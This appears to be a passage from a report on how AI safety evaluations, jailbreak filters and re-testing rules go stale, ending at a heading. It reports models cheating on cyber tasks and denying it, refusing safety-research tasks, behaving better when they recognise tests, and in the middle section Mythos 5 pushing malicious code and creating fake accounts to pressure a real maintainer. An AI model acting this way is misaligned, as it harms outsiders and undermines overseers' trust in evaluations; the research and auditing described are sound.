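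### Reviewing unflagged traffic

Labels let operators measure errors directly instead of inferring them. Yu and colleagues track four rates: the share of harmful items that are flagged, the share of harmless items that pass, the share of flags that are correct, and the share of unflagged items that are harmless. Each is a running average that gives more weight to recent items. If any rate moves beyond a set limit, a second test checks whether the change is real. A single overall error rate would be less sensitive because it stays the same when misses rise and false alarms fall by equal numbers.

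Their method needs a correct label for every item, which few operators have. Many review only what the filter flags, which gives just one of the four rates, the share of flags that are correct. In the chatbot example, that share stayed at 49% while the misses rose twentyfold. To estimate the other three rates, people have to review a random sample of what the filter let through.

Even a small random sample of unflagged prompts can reveal a large failure, including one caused by an attack that nobody had thought to test. About 1 in 2,000 unflagged prompts was harmful before the new jailbreak, compared with about 1 in 96 afterwards. The chance that a random sample of 300 would contain at least one harmful prompt therefore rose from 14% to 96%.

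Showing that the miss rate is low is much harder. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 3,000 unflagged prompts, up to 0.1% of all unflagged prompts could still be harmful. That would be 99 missed prompts a day, compared with the 950 that the filter catches, so the miss rate could be as high as 9%. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, so labeling 3,000 would take more than five weeks.

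Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on items with low p-values, scores near the threshold or disagreement between detectors. The operator must then correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the miss rate. Part of the sample should remain random, because confident errors will not appear in any of these groups.

### Planted test items

The operator can also plant known harmful items in the live traffic, marked so that nobody acts on them, and count how many the filter misses. Every planted item helps measure the miss rate, whereas most items in a random sample are harmless and don't.

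If the true miss rate is m, the chance that the filter misses none of n independent items is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 300 items,

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or just under 1%. Statisticians call the shortcut 3/n the rule of three. It gives 3% for 100 items and 0.3% for 1,000. If the filter misses one of the 300 items, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

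This holds only if the items are independent. An operator might make 300 jailbreak prompts by pairing each of ten exploits with thirty harmful requests. If the filter recognises exploits and ignores the requests, the set amounts to only ten trials, and a perfect result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26% on new exploits.

The limit also applies only to the kind of item planted. Nakajima and Mizuno's frozen GPT-4 detector could pass a test with 300 planted GPT-4 rewrites and still be useless against GPT-5. Planted items therefore need to include output from new generators and recently reported attacks. Random review is still necessary to find unreported attacks.

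Planted items can also show whether traffic reaches the filter. A few planted prompts sent through contractors' accounts could have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons screening on the first day.

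## Signs that an evaluation no longer measures what it claims

An evaluation can keep producing scores after they stop measuring what it claims to measure. The effect on a safety claim depends on whether the error overstates or understates the danger. If the answers have leaked into training data, scores come out too high, but a low score is still evidence that a model lacks the ability. Faulty grading, poor tools and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test all make the model look less dangerous than it is.

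### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, had errors in both directions. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each problem consists of an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the project's developers resolved it. The model has to change the code without seeing the grading tests, and it has to pass all of them. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others check that nothing else has broken.

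Some tests in the SWE-bench coding benchmark rejected correct fixes, and some problem descriptions were too vague to work from. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. A test that marked correct work as wrong would have made models look less autonomous than they were.

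The first sign of trouble with SWE-bench Verified was that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. This plateau reflected the limits of either the models or the test. To find out which, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

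| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct fix doesn't need | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions that the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails immediately. In another, the project's developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

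The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, so the best model, at 80.9%, was close to the practical maximum. This maximum is approximate, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems and some of the faulty ones are extremely difficult rather than impossible.

A model can score above the ceiling if it has memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the total improvement over the previous six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so memorization doesn't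 necessarily explain the whole improvement. But a six-point gain on this benchmark was no longer good evidence of better programming.

Grading can also be too lenient. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. Testers can find such cases by reading the transcripts of successful attempts. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find them because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

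### Checking for contamination

The most direct check is to see whether a model can recite the answers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, official fix and tests for every problem, and let it spend 15 turns trying to draw details out of each of three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and a second judge checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced official fixes or exact details of some problems, and Gemini needed only a problem's ID number to do so.

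A model that reproduces a programmer's comment word for word, as Opus 4.5 did, is unlikely to have guessed it, so the match is strong evidence that the model trained on the item. Failure to reproduce the text proves little, because a model can learn from a solution without being able to recite it. A match also doesn't show how much the score is inflated. To estimate that, testers have to compare scores on the public items with scores on items that the model cannot have memorised.

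Paraphrasing is the easiest way to make such items. The tester changes the wording but not the problem, such as by renaming the functions and files in code. If the score falls, the model was probably relying on the original wording. But a model that has memorised the idea behind a fix may still recognise the problem, and a careless rewrite can make an item harder. For a stricter test in mathematics, the tester can change the numbers so that the old answer is wrong. A model that still gives it is working from memory.

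Another option is to compare items from before and after the model's training data ended. Desai and colleagues did this for AI-text detection with their 200 recent stories. The difficulty is that newer items may simply be harder. An older model whose training ended before either group appeared can serve as a control, as in this invented example:

| | 300 older items | 100 newer items | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
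| New model | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Older model | 50% | 44% | 6 points |

The older model had seen neither group, so its lower score on the newer items suggests that they are harder. Contamination might explain the remaining 6 points. With so few items, the standard error of that figure is about 8 points, so the true value could easily be zero. Ten times as many items would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points.

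Testers who can't wait for new material can write new items to the same specification and keep them private. They can match the difficulty by trying the old and new items on people or on older models. This is the most expensive method, and it works only until the new items leak.

A different benchmark is a poor substitute for matched items. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified but 45.9% on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and concludes that half of its apparent skill was leakage. The gap doesn't establish this, because Pro may also be harder for a model that has seen neither benchmark. OpenAI's probe did find contamination in Pro, but it was much rarer than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

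### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness matters most in tests of whether a model will do something harmful when it has the chance. One way to measure this awareness is to count the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. This count misses runs in which the model recognises the test but doesn't write that down.

Anthropic also looks inside the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations reviews each transcript, and a judge model gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collected the share of audit transcripts at or above that level:

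| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Models' awareness of being tested doesn't rise with every release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. According to a summary by Nexairi Mentis, Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but both models frequently refused the research tasks. A model can't sabotage a task it refuses, so a high refusal rate leaves fewer runs that test for sabotage.

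The awareness rates cannot be used to correct a safety result, because they don't show how the model would have behaved without that awareness. cheema complains that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. If the model behaved well in 99% of audits, it might have behaved badly in many of the 43% of runs that showed awareness, or in none of them, had it not been aware.

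A developer can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its results by suppressing that awareness. The developer finds the pattern of activations that accompanies recognition of a test, subtracts it while the model works, and repeats the evaluation. If harmful behaviour increases, the model was probably behaving better because it recognised the test. If nothing changes, the developer still has to confirm that the model stopped recognising tests. Altering activations can also impair a model in general, so the developer should compare the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

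Outside testers usually can't alter a model's activations. They can remove clues that the situation is artificial and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

In July 2026, the UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network but left it connected to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the challenge in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

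Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run with simulated tools. They restarted the model just before the attack, gave it a written summary of its work so far, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16, it went ahead with the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

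Better evidence that the target was real changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions, so the model would have done well on a test made only of questions. Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also often attacked when they had answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their own answers.

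They then built 100 new scenarios, with Opus 5 simulating the surroundings, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to learn why the other runs stopped before that point.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
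| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs and identified the test's purpose in 45% when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were safer or only better at noticing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about the cause.

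A rough calculation suggests that some of Opus 5's improvement over Mythos 5 is real and not just the result of recognising the test, though it doesn't show how much. If Opus 5 attacked as often as Mythos 5 (60%) when it didn't recognise the test, and never when it did, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs (1 − 0.01/0.60) to bring its overall rate down to 1%. That is possible, since a model can recognise a test without saying so, but it is about three times the 32% that Anthropic measured for Opus 5 in its own audits. The comparison is loose because those audits used other scenarios.

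GPT-5.5's zero in the table is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The model mostly stopped because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack more often when attacks are easier.

Another kind of suspicion can make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fake, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. A model that believes nobody can be hurt may attack more often than it would in real use, so Astra's 32% attack rate could be too high. But models also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues, citing OpenAI, report that a model treated its situation as simulated in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. They recommend taking harmful behaviour seriously even when the model has called its surroundings a simulation.

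### Scores that rise with better tools or more attempts

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of. If a score jumps when testers improve the tools or prompts or allow more attempts, the earlier score understated what the model could do. Opus 4.6's score jumped this way when Anthropic changed the scaffold.

A tester can check for the problem before anyone finds better tools by plotting the score against the number of attempts or the amount of text the model may process. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Mythos Preview's curve was still rising at 100 million tokens when the model failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in April 2026. Tech Jack Solutions reports that an institute update on 13 May included a successful attack, so the April failure was useful for about five weeks at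 most as evidence for ruling out that capability.

Testers should also count the runs that ended because the token budget ran out. In the experiment with 100 scenarios, Opus 4.8 reached its million-token limit in 153 of 200 runs. It created a fake identity in 27% of runs but influenced a human reviewer in only 6%, a much steeper drop than for other models. Järviniemi and colleagues think longer runs might have produced more attacks, so the 8% in the table partly reflects the test's setup.

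A change of scaffold makes it hard to compare models over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026. Suppose an old model scored 40% with an old scaffold and a new model scores 70% with a new one. If the old model reaches 55% with the new scaffold, half of the 30-point rise came from the scaffold. A claim that the old model could solve at most 40% of the problems was wrong from the start, even if nobody could have known at the time.

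### Harder tests and real outcomes

Every capability evaluation is a proxy for something its makers care about more. When its scores diverge from a more realistic measure, it may no longer be a good proxy. For example, CyberGym scores barely separated two models that differed widely at writing Firefox exploits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) says that as models improve, the institute's undefended simulated networks will also stop distinguishing the most capable ones.

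Developers use written questions to judge whether a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Anthropic's trials with biologists go further, but they end with a written protocol that someone would still have to carry out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory step directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

In a trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use leading language models, running without safety classifiers, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was completing three of the tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with language models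 completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit from the models.

The benefit looks much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices scored 0.53 with the models and 0.58 without them. The two studies used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that high scores on computer-based tests can overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

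Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. For example, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and participants struggled to get usable help with assembling DNA. The second is that people may need to see some skills performed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

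#### Limits of the trial

The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Because far fewer people succeeded than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The group that had the models did better on less strict measures. In that group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and more people reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined all five tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.6. This is fairly good evidence against a very large benefit, but it is consistent with a modest one or none.

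More skilled users might also have got more from the same models. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image for the models to examine. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Participants in the trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added partway through. By the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, developers had released Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, so any claim about how much the newest models help novices was already out of date. The gap between test scores and laboratory work may last longer, but a model that designs DNA sequences more reliably could narrow it. Checking this would require another trial, and this one took about 23,000 hours of participants'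 time.

### The signs compared

The table lists the signs from earliest to latest. The ratings are judgements based on the cases in this section, because nobody has measured how often each sign is wrong.

| Sign | When it can first appear | How often it misleads | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading rejects correct answers | Before the first use, if people check the items | Rarely | Reviewers may overlook a stated requirement |
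| The model recites an answer | First test of a new model | Rarely if it recites, often if it doesn't | A model can learn from an item without being able to recite it |
| The score is still rising at the largest budget | First test of a new model | Rarely | Extra attempts can add lucky guesses |
| The model mentions being tested | First test of a new model | Often | Recognition can be silent, and a mention may not affect behaviour |
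| The score falls on paraphrased items | Days later | Sometimes | The rewrite may have made the items harder |
| The score falls on fresh or post-cutoff items | Weeks or months later | Sometimes | New items may be harder, and small samples are noisy |
| The score and a harder test move apart | When someone builds the harder test | Often | The harder test may measure a different skill |
| A trial with people finds no benefit | Eight months after the start, for the trial by Hong and colleagues | Often, if few people succeed | The trial may be too small, and newer models will have appeared |

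## How often existing rules and certification schemes require re-testing

Most rules for advanced AI require developers to test a model when it is new or has changed. Few require anyone to check that the tests still work, so a company can comply fully while relying on a saturated benchmark.

AI companies wrote the first of these rules themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out how each company looks for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Governments have since added laws and agreements. The table compares these with AV-Comparatives' antivirus tests, reported in *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical software that changes after approval.

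| Rule | What must be tested or reviewed | Interval | Trigger | Who checks | Must the tests be re-validated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risks of all public models and some internal ones | 3–6 months | A significantly more capable model | The company, and outside reviewers in some cases | No |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Dangerous capabilities | None | Each deployment the framework covers | An internal advisory group and a board committee | Yes, "periodic" |
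| EU Code of Practice | Risks of each covered model | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A material change in the model, its use or the evidence | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators with exceptions | If their validity comes into doubt |
| California, SB 53 | The developer's safety framework, and new models | 1 year for the framework | A new or substantially modified model | The developer, with state enforcement | No |
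| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer's safety framework | 1 year | A safety incident must be reported | The developer, with state enforcement | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | 1 year | None | An independent auditor | Depends on the audit's scope |
| White House accord | Internal controls | Not yet set | Not yet set | Outside auditors | Not yet set |
| AV-Comparatives | The latest version of each antivirus product | Two four-month reports a year | None | An independent laboratory | Yes, with new samples each time |
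| FDA change plans | Changed medical software | None | Each planned change | The maker, under a plan the FDA has approved | Only if the plan says so |

### Triggers based on compute

Early company policies tied testing to computing power. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, so using three times the computing power with algorithms three times as efficient is a ninefold increase.

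Anthropic's time limit between evaluations was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it doubled the limit to six months to avoid rushed work, after one round of evaluations finished three days late. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. These gaps are a better reason to double the interval than a three-day delay, which is a weak one, because a test that understates a model's ability will keep understating it no matter how often it is repeated.

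In February 2026, Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, replaced these triggers with regular reports and a judgement about capability. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Its 2025 version ties evaluations to deployments instead.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The alarm level depended on the interval, since a test was supposed to raise an alarm if the model might reach a dangerous capability before the next round. The February 2025 version kept the early-warning tests but specified only that they be run regularly. Without a stated interval, outsiders can't tell how large the safety margin needs to be.

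### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. Each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so its evidence can be seven months old when the next report appears.

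Anthropic can release several models between reports. It published reports in February and August 2026, and in between it published system cards for Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Opus 5. Its policy also requires the company to publish a new analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

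Anthropic applied an earlier version of this requirement to Mythos Preview, according to the model's card. It judged the model significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the February report, and re-examined each type of risk. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but it was less confident than for any earlier model that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

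Staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the card appeared. The policy now gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model that poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But the 30 days start when the company determines that the model poses those risks, not when staff start using it.

Both requirements depend on Anthropic's ability to tell which model is more capable, which becomes harder as its tests saturate. The company had to rely partly on three runs of a protein-design task to judge that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 in biology. A stale test can therefore fail both to rule out a danger and to trigger the analysis needed to find it.

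#### Tests and classifiers

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to re-validate its tests. Anthropic dropped the policy's list of prespecified evaluations in 2024, partly because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This lets the company replace a stale test quickly. The company still does some re-validation without being required to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes evaluations of the company's internal monitoring and lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

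Anthropic promises that its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and that it will continually look for jailbreaks. It sets no maximum miss rate and no interval for measuring one. The comparison is also ambiguous. If Anthropic tested both the old and new classifiers on current attacks, the old ones would probably do badly, so the standard would become easier to meet every year. It would become harder to meet if the new classifiers had to match the old ones' original miss rate on current attacks.

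Anthropic has made frequent testing of these classifiers more practical. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and, between April and September 2026, compared its findings with those from bug bounties, which pay outsiders to break the filters. In October, the company declared that it had met its goal of at least matching the bounty hunters. It isn't required to keep running the system at any particular frequency, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, notes that the company doesn't treat its roadmap goals as hard commitments.

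#### Outside review

An outside review of a Risk Report is required in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The second is when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, requests a review. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and comment on its reasoning, so they could object to a stale test.

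Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer can confirm that a report came out on time without assessing the quality of its tests.

Risk Reports must also disclose changes to safeguards since the previous report. The August report revealed the 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons screening, and Constantin reports that the company downgraded its February verdict.

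### OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company tests for them during development and before each deployment the framework covers. Because it now releases models more often, it relies on "scalable" evaluations, which it can run quickly on every model, and checks those evaluations with periodic "deeper dives".

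This is a clearer commitment to re-validating tests than Anthropic's policy contains. But OpenAI gives no interval for "periodic", so it could comply by doing one deep check every three months or one every two years.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a trial with human participants that a developer may run outside its normal testing cycle. The trial checks whether lacking the skills measured by the developer's quick tests is really what stops a novice. The report also says that developers typically create harder tests or find new tasks when existing ones no longer distinguish successive models, but it gives no deadline for doing so.

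The same report describes clearing a new model because it scores consistently below one the developer has already judged safe. This saves time, but can hide how old the evidence is. Suppose a developer clears model A after a trial with biologists, then clears model B because it scores below A on a benchmark, and model C because it scores below B. All three clearances depend on the trial of A. If the benchmark has gone stale, running it again on model D will not show the problem.

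OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Under the framework, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools may bring out more. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might stop holding. A claim can then lapse as soon as one of those conditions occurs, regardless of the date.

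#### A framework under revision

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dates from 2023, and models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it described. One unreleased model had also broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that applies only above a certain level of capability can't protect anyone if the developer underestimates the model. OpenAI now requires classifiers to monitor every token during reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as its Sol models. This monitoring is meant to raise an alarm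 within 30 minutes and uses about 20% more computing power.

The old framework, which has two levels, still applied in September. In August, OpenAI said its Astra model might have reached the higher level, Critical, for cybersecurity. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model had reached it. New evidence about an unreleased model changed the assessment within about a month, much less than Anthropic's minimum reporting interval.

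In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which four outside groups (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) assess the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside. These groups could check whether a classifier's last validation still applies, which is hard to judge from a published system card.

### Laws and the White House accord

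The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers to assess a covered model before placing it on the market and to send a report to the EU's AI Office. They must update the report if they have reason to think their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use.

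The Code also lists as a reason to act a development that undermines the external validity of earlier evaluations, meaning how well their results apply outside the test. Discovering that a public benchmark has leaked into the training data could count. No other AI law or agreement in the table lists a stale test as a reason to act. But the developer still has to notice the problem, and the Code doesn't set a schedule for checking.

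Developers also have to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed. That exception is reasonable if the first tests used good tools, but risky if they understated what the model could do, as a test with the standard scaffold did for Opus 4.6.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers have to review their safety frameworks every year. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they also have to publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk. Each developer's framework explains how it decides that a modification is substantial. By default, developers also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, but none of these requirements obliges them to re-validate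 a test.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build large frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. An incident report may show that a classifier is stale, but only after the classifier has failed.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit is too slow to catch a jailbreak that spreads in a week, but it could still be useful if the auditor asks when each test was last validated and what the result was. An auditor who checks only whether the company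 followed its own framework would accept any test the framework allows.

The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include re-validation, but the two deadlines are only for setting up the checks.

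### GPT-5.2 Pro

Rules that apply to each new model can miss a more powerful way of running an existing one. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, a more powerful version of the standard GPT-5.2 Thinking, on 11 December 2025 without a system card. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) say in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that they noticed the missing card after mistakenly running Pro instead of Thinking on a biology benchmark. Pro scored 78.3% without tools on questions about scientific figures, similar to Opus 4.6 with tools.

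Opus 4.6 came out eight weeks after GPT-5.2 Pro. By one estimate, Pro was probably the strongest model available until then for some biology tasks that could be misused, yet it had no published safety results. The same thing happened in March 2026, when OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but not for GPT-5.4 Pro.

They later corrected the post. The practice went back at least to o3-pro, and the Pro versions were probably the Thinking models with scaffolding that runs several lines of reasoning and picks the best, rather than separate models. A commenter inferred, partly from what OpenAI had said about o3-pro, that the company believes its own scaffolding doesn't make a model unsafe if the model is safe even with scaffolding built by an attacker.

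That argument works only if the underlying model had a comparable number of attempts in the tests. If a model solves a dangerous task 30% of the time, scaffolding that made eight independent attempts and always selected the best one would succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸), though real scaffolding selects less reliably.

OpenAI acknowledged this problem in the GPT-5 system card. It tested the Pro version on biology because running several attempts in parallel could improve the results, and because the Thinking version was already close to the High threshold. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to test a Pro version, but outsiders need to know how close the standard model is to the threshold. The post doesn't show that OpenAI skipped internal tests of GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro. Mahajan and the co-author suspect that it ran fewer tests on GPT-5.4 Pro. They considered that model highly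 unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers also protect it.

The EU's Code addresses this gap most directly by giving increased computing power at the time of use as an example of a change that can require an updated report. Under California's law, any reporting requirement depends on whether a Pro version counts as a new or substantially modified model.

### Antivirus certification

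AV-Comparatives tests products against malware that is spreading at the time. Its 2026 cycle began with a short factsheet on February and March. The main reports come out in June and November. Each covers four months and includes a false alarm test and awards, which are based on many attacks over that period.

The laboratory constantly renews its test items. It looks at tens of thousands of malicious web addresses a year and discards duplicates, sites that have disappeared and attacks that no longer work on an updated copy of Windows. No AI rule in the table makes such renewal routine. Because the items change, scores from different periods aren't directly comparable, as the attacks may have become easier or harder. Comparing products tested on the same attacks avoids this problem.

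The products can also download updates and query their makers' servers during the test, so the results measure how well the whole service works, including its maintenance. The laboratory's older retrospective tests measured how quickly a product would become less effective without updates, which the current results don't show.

The factsheet describes 200 test cases, although it also gives the number as 212. A product that blocked all 200 could still miss up to about 1.5% of similar attacks. AV-Comparatives also warns that a 100% score covers only the widespread malware in the test.

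Operators of jailbreak filters and AI-text detectors could copy much of this, because new attacks and new AI-written text are plentiful. Developers of capability evaluations would find it harder, because long tasks cost far more to create than malicious web addresses do to collect.

### Pre-approved changes to medical software

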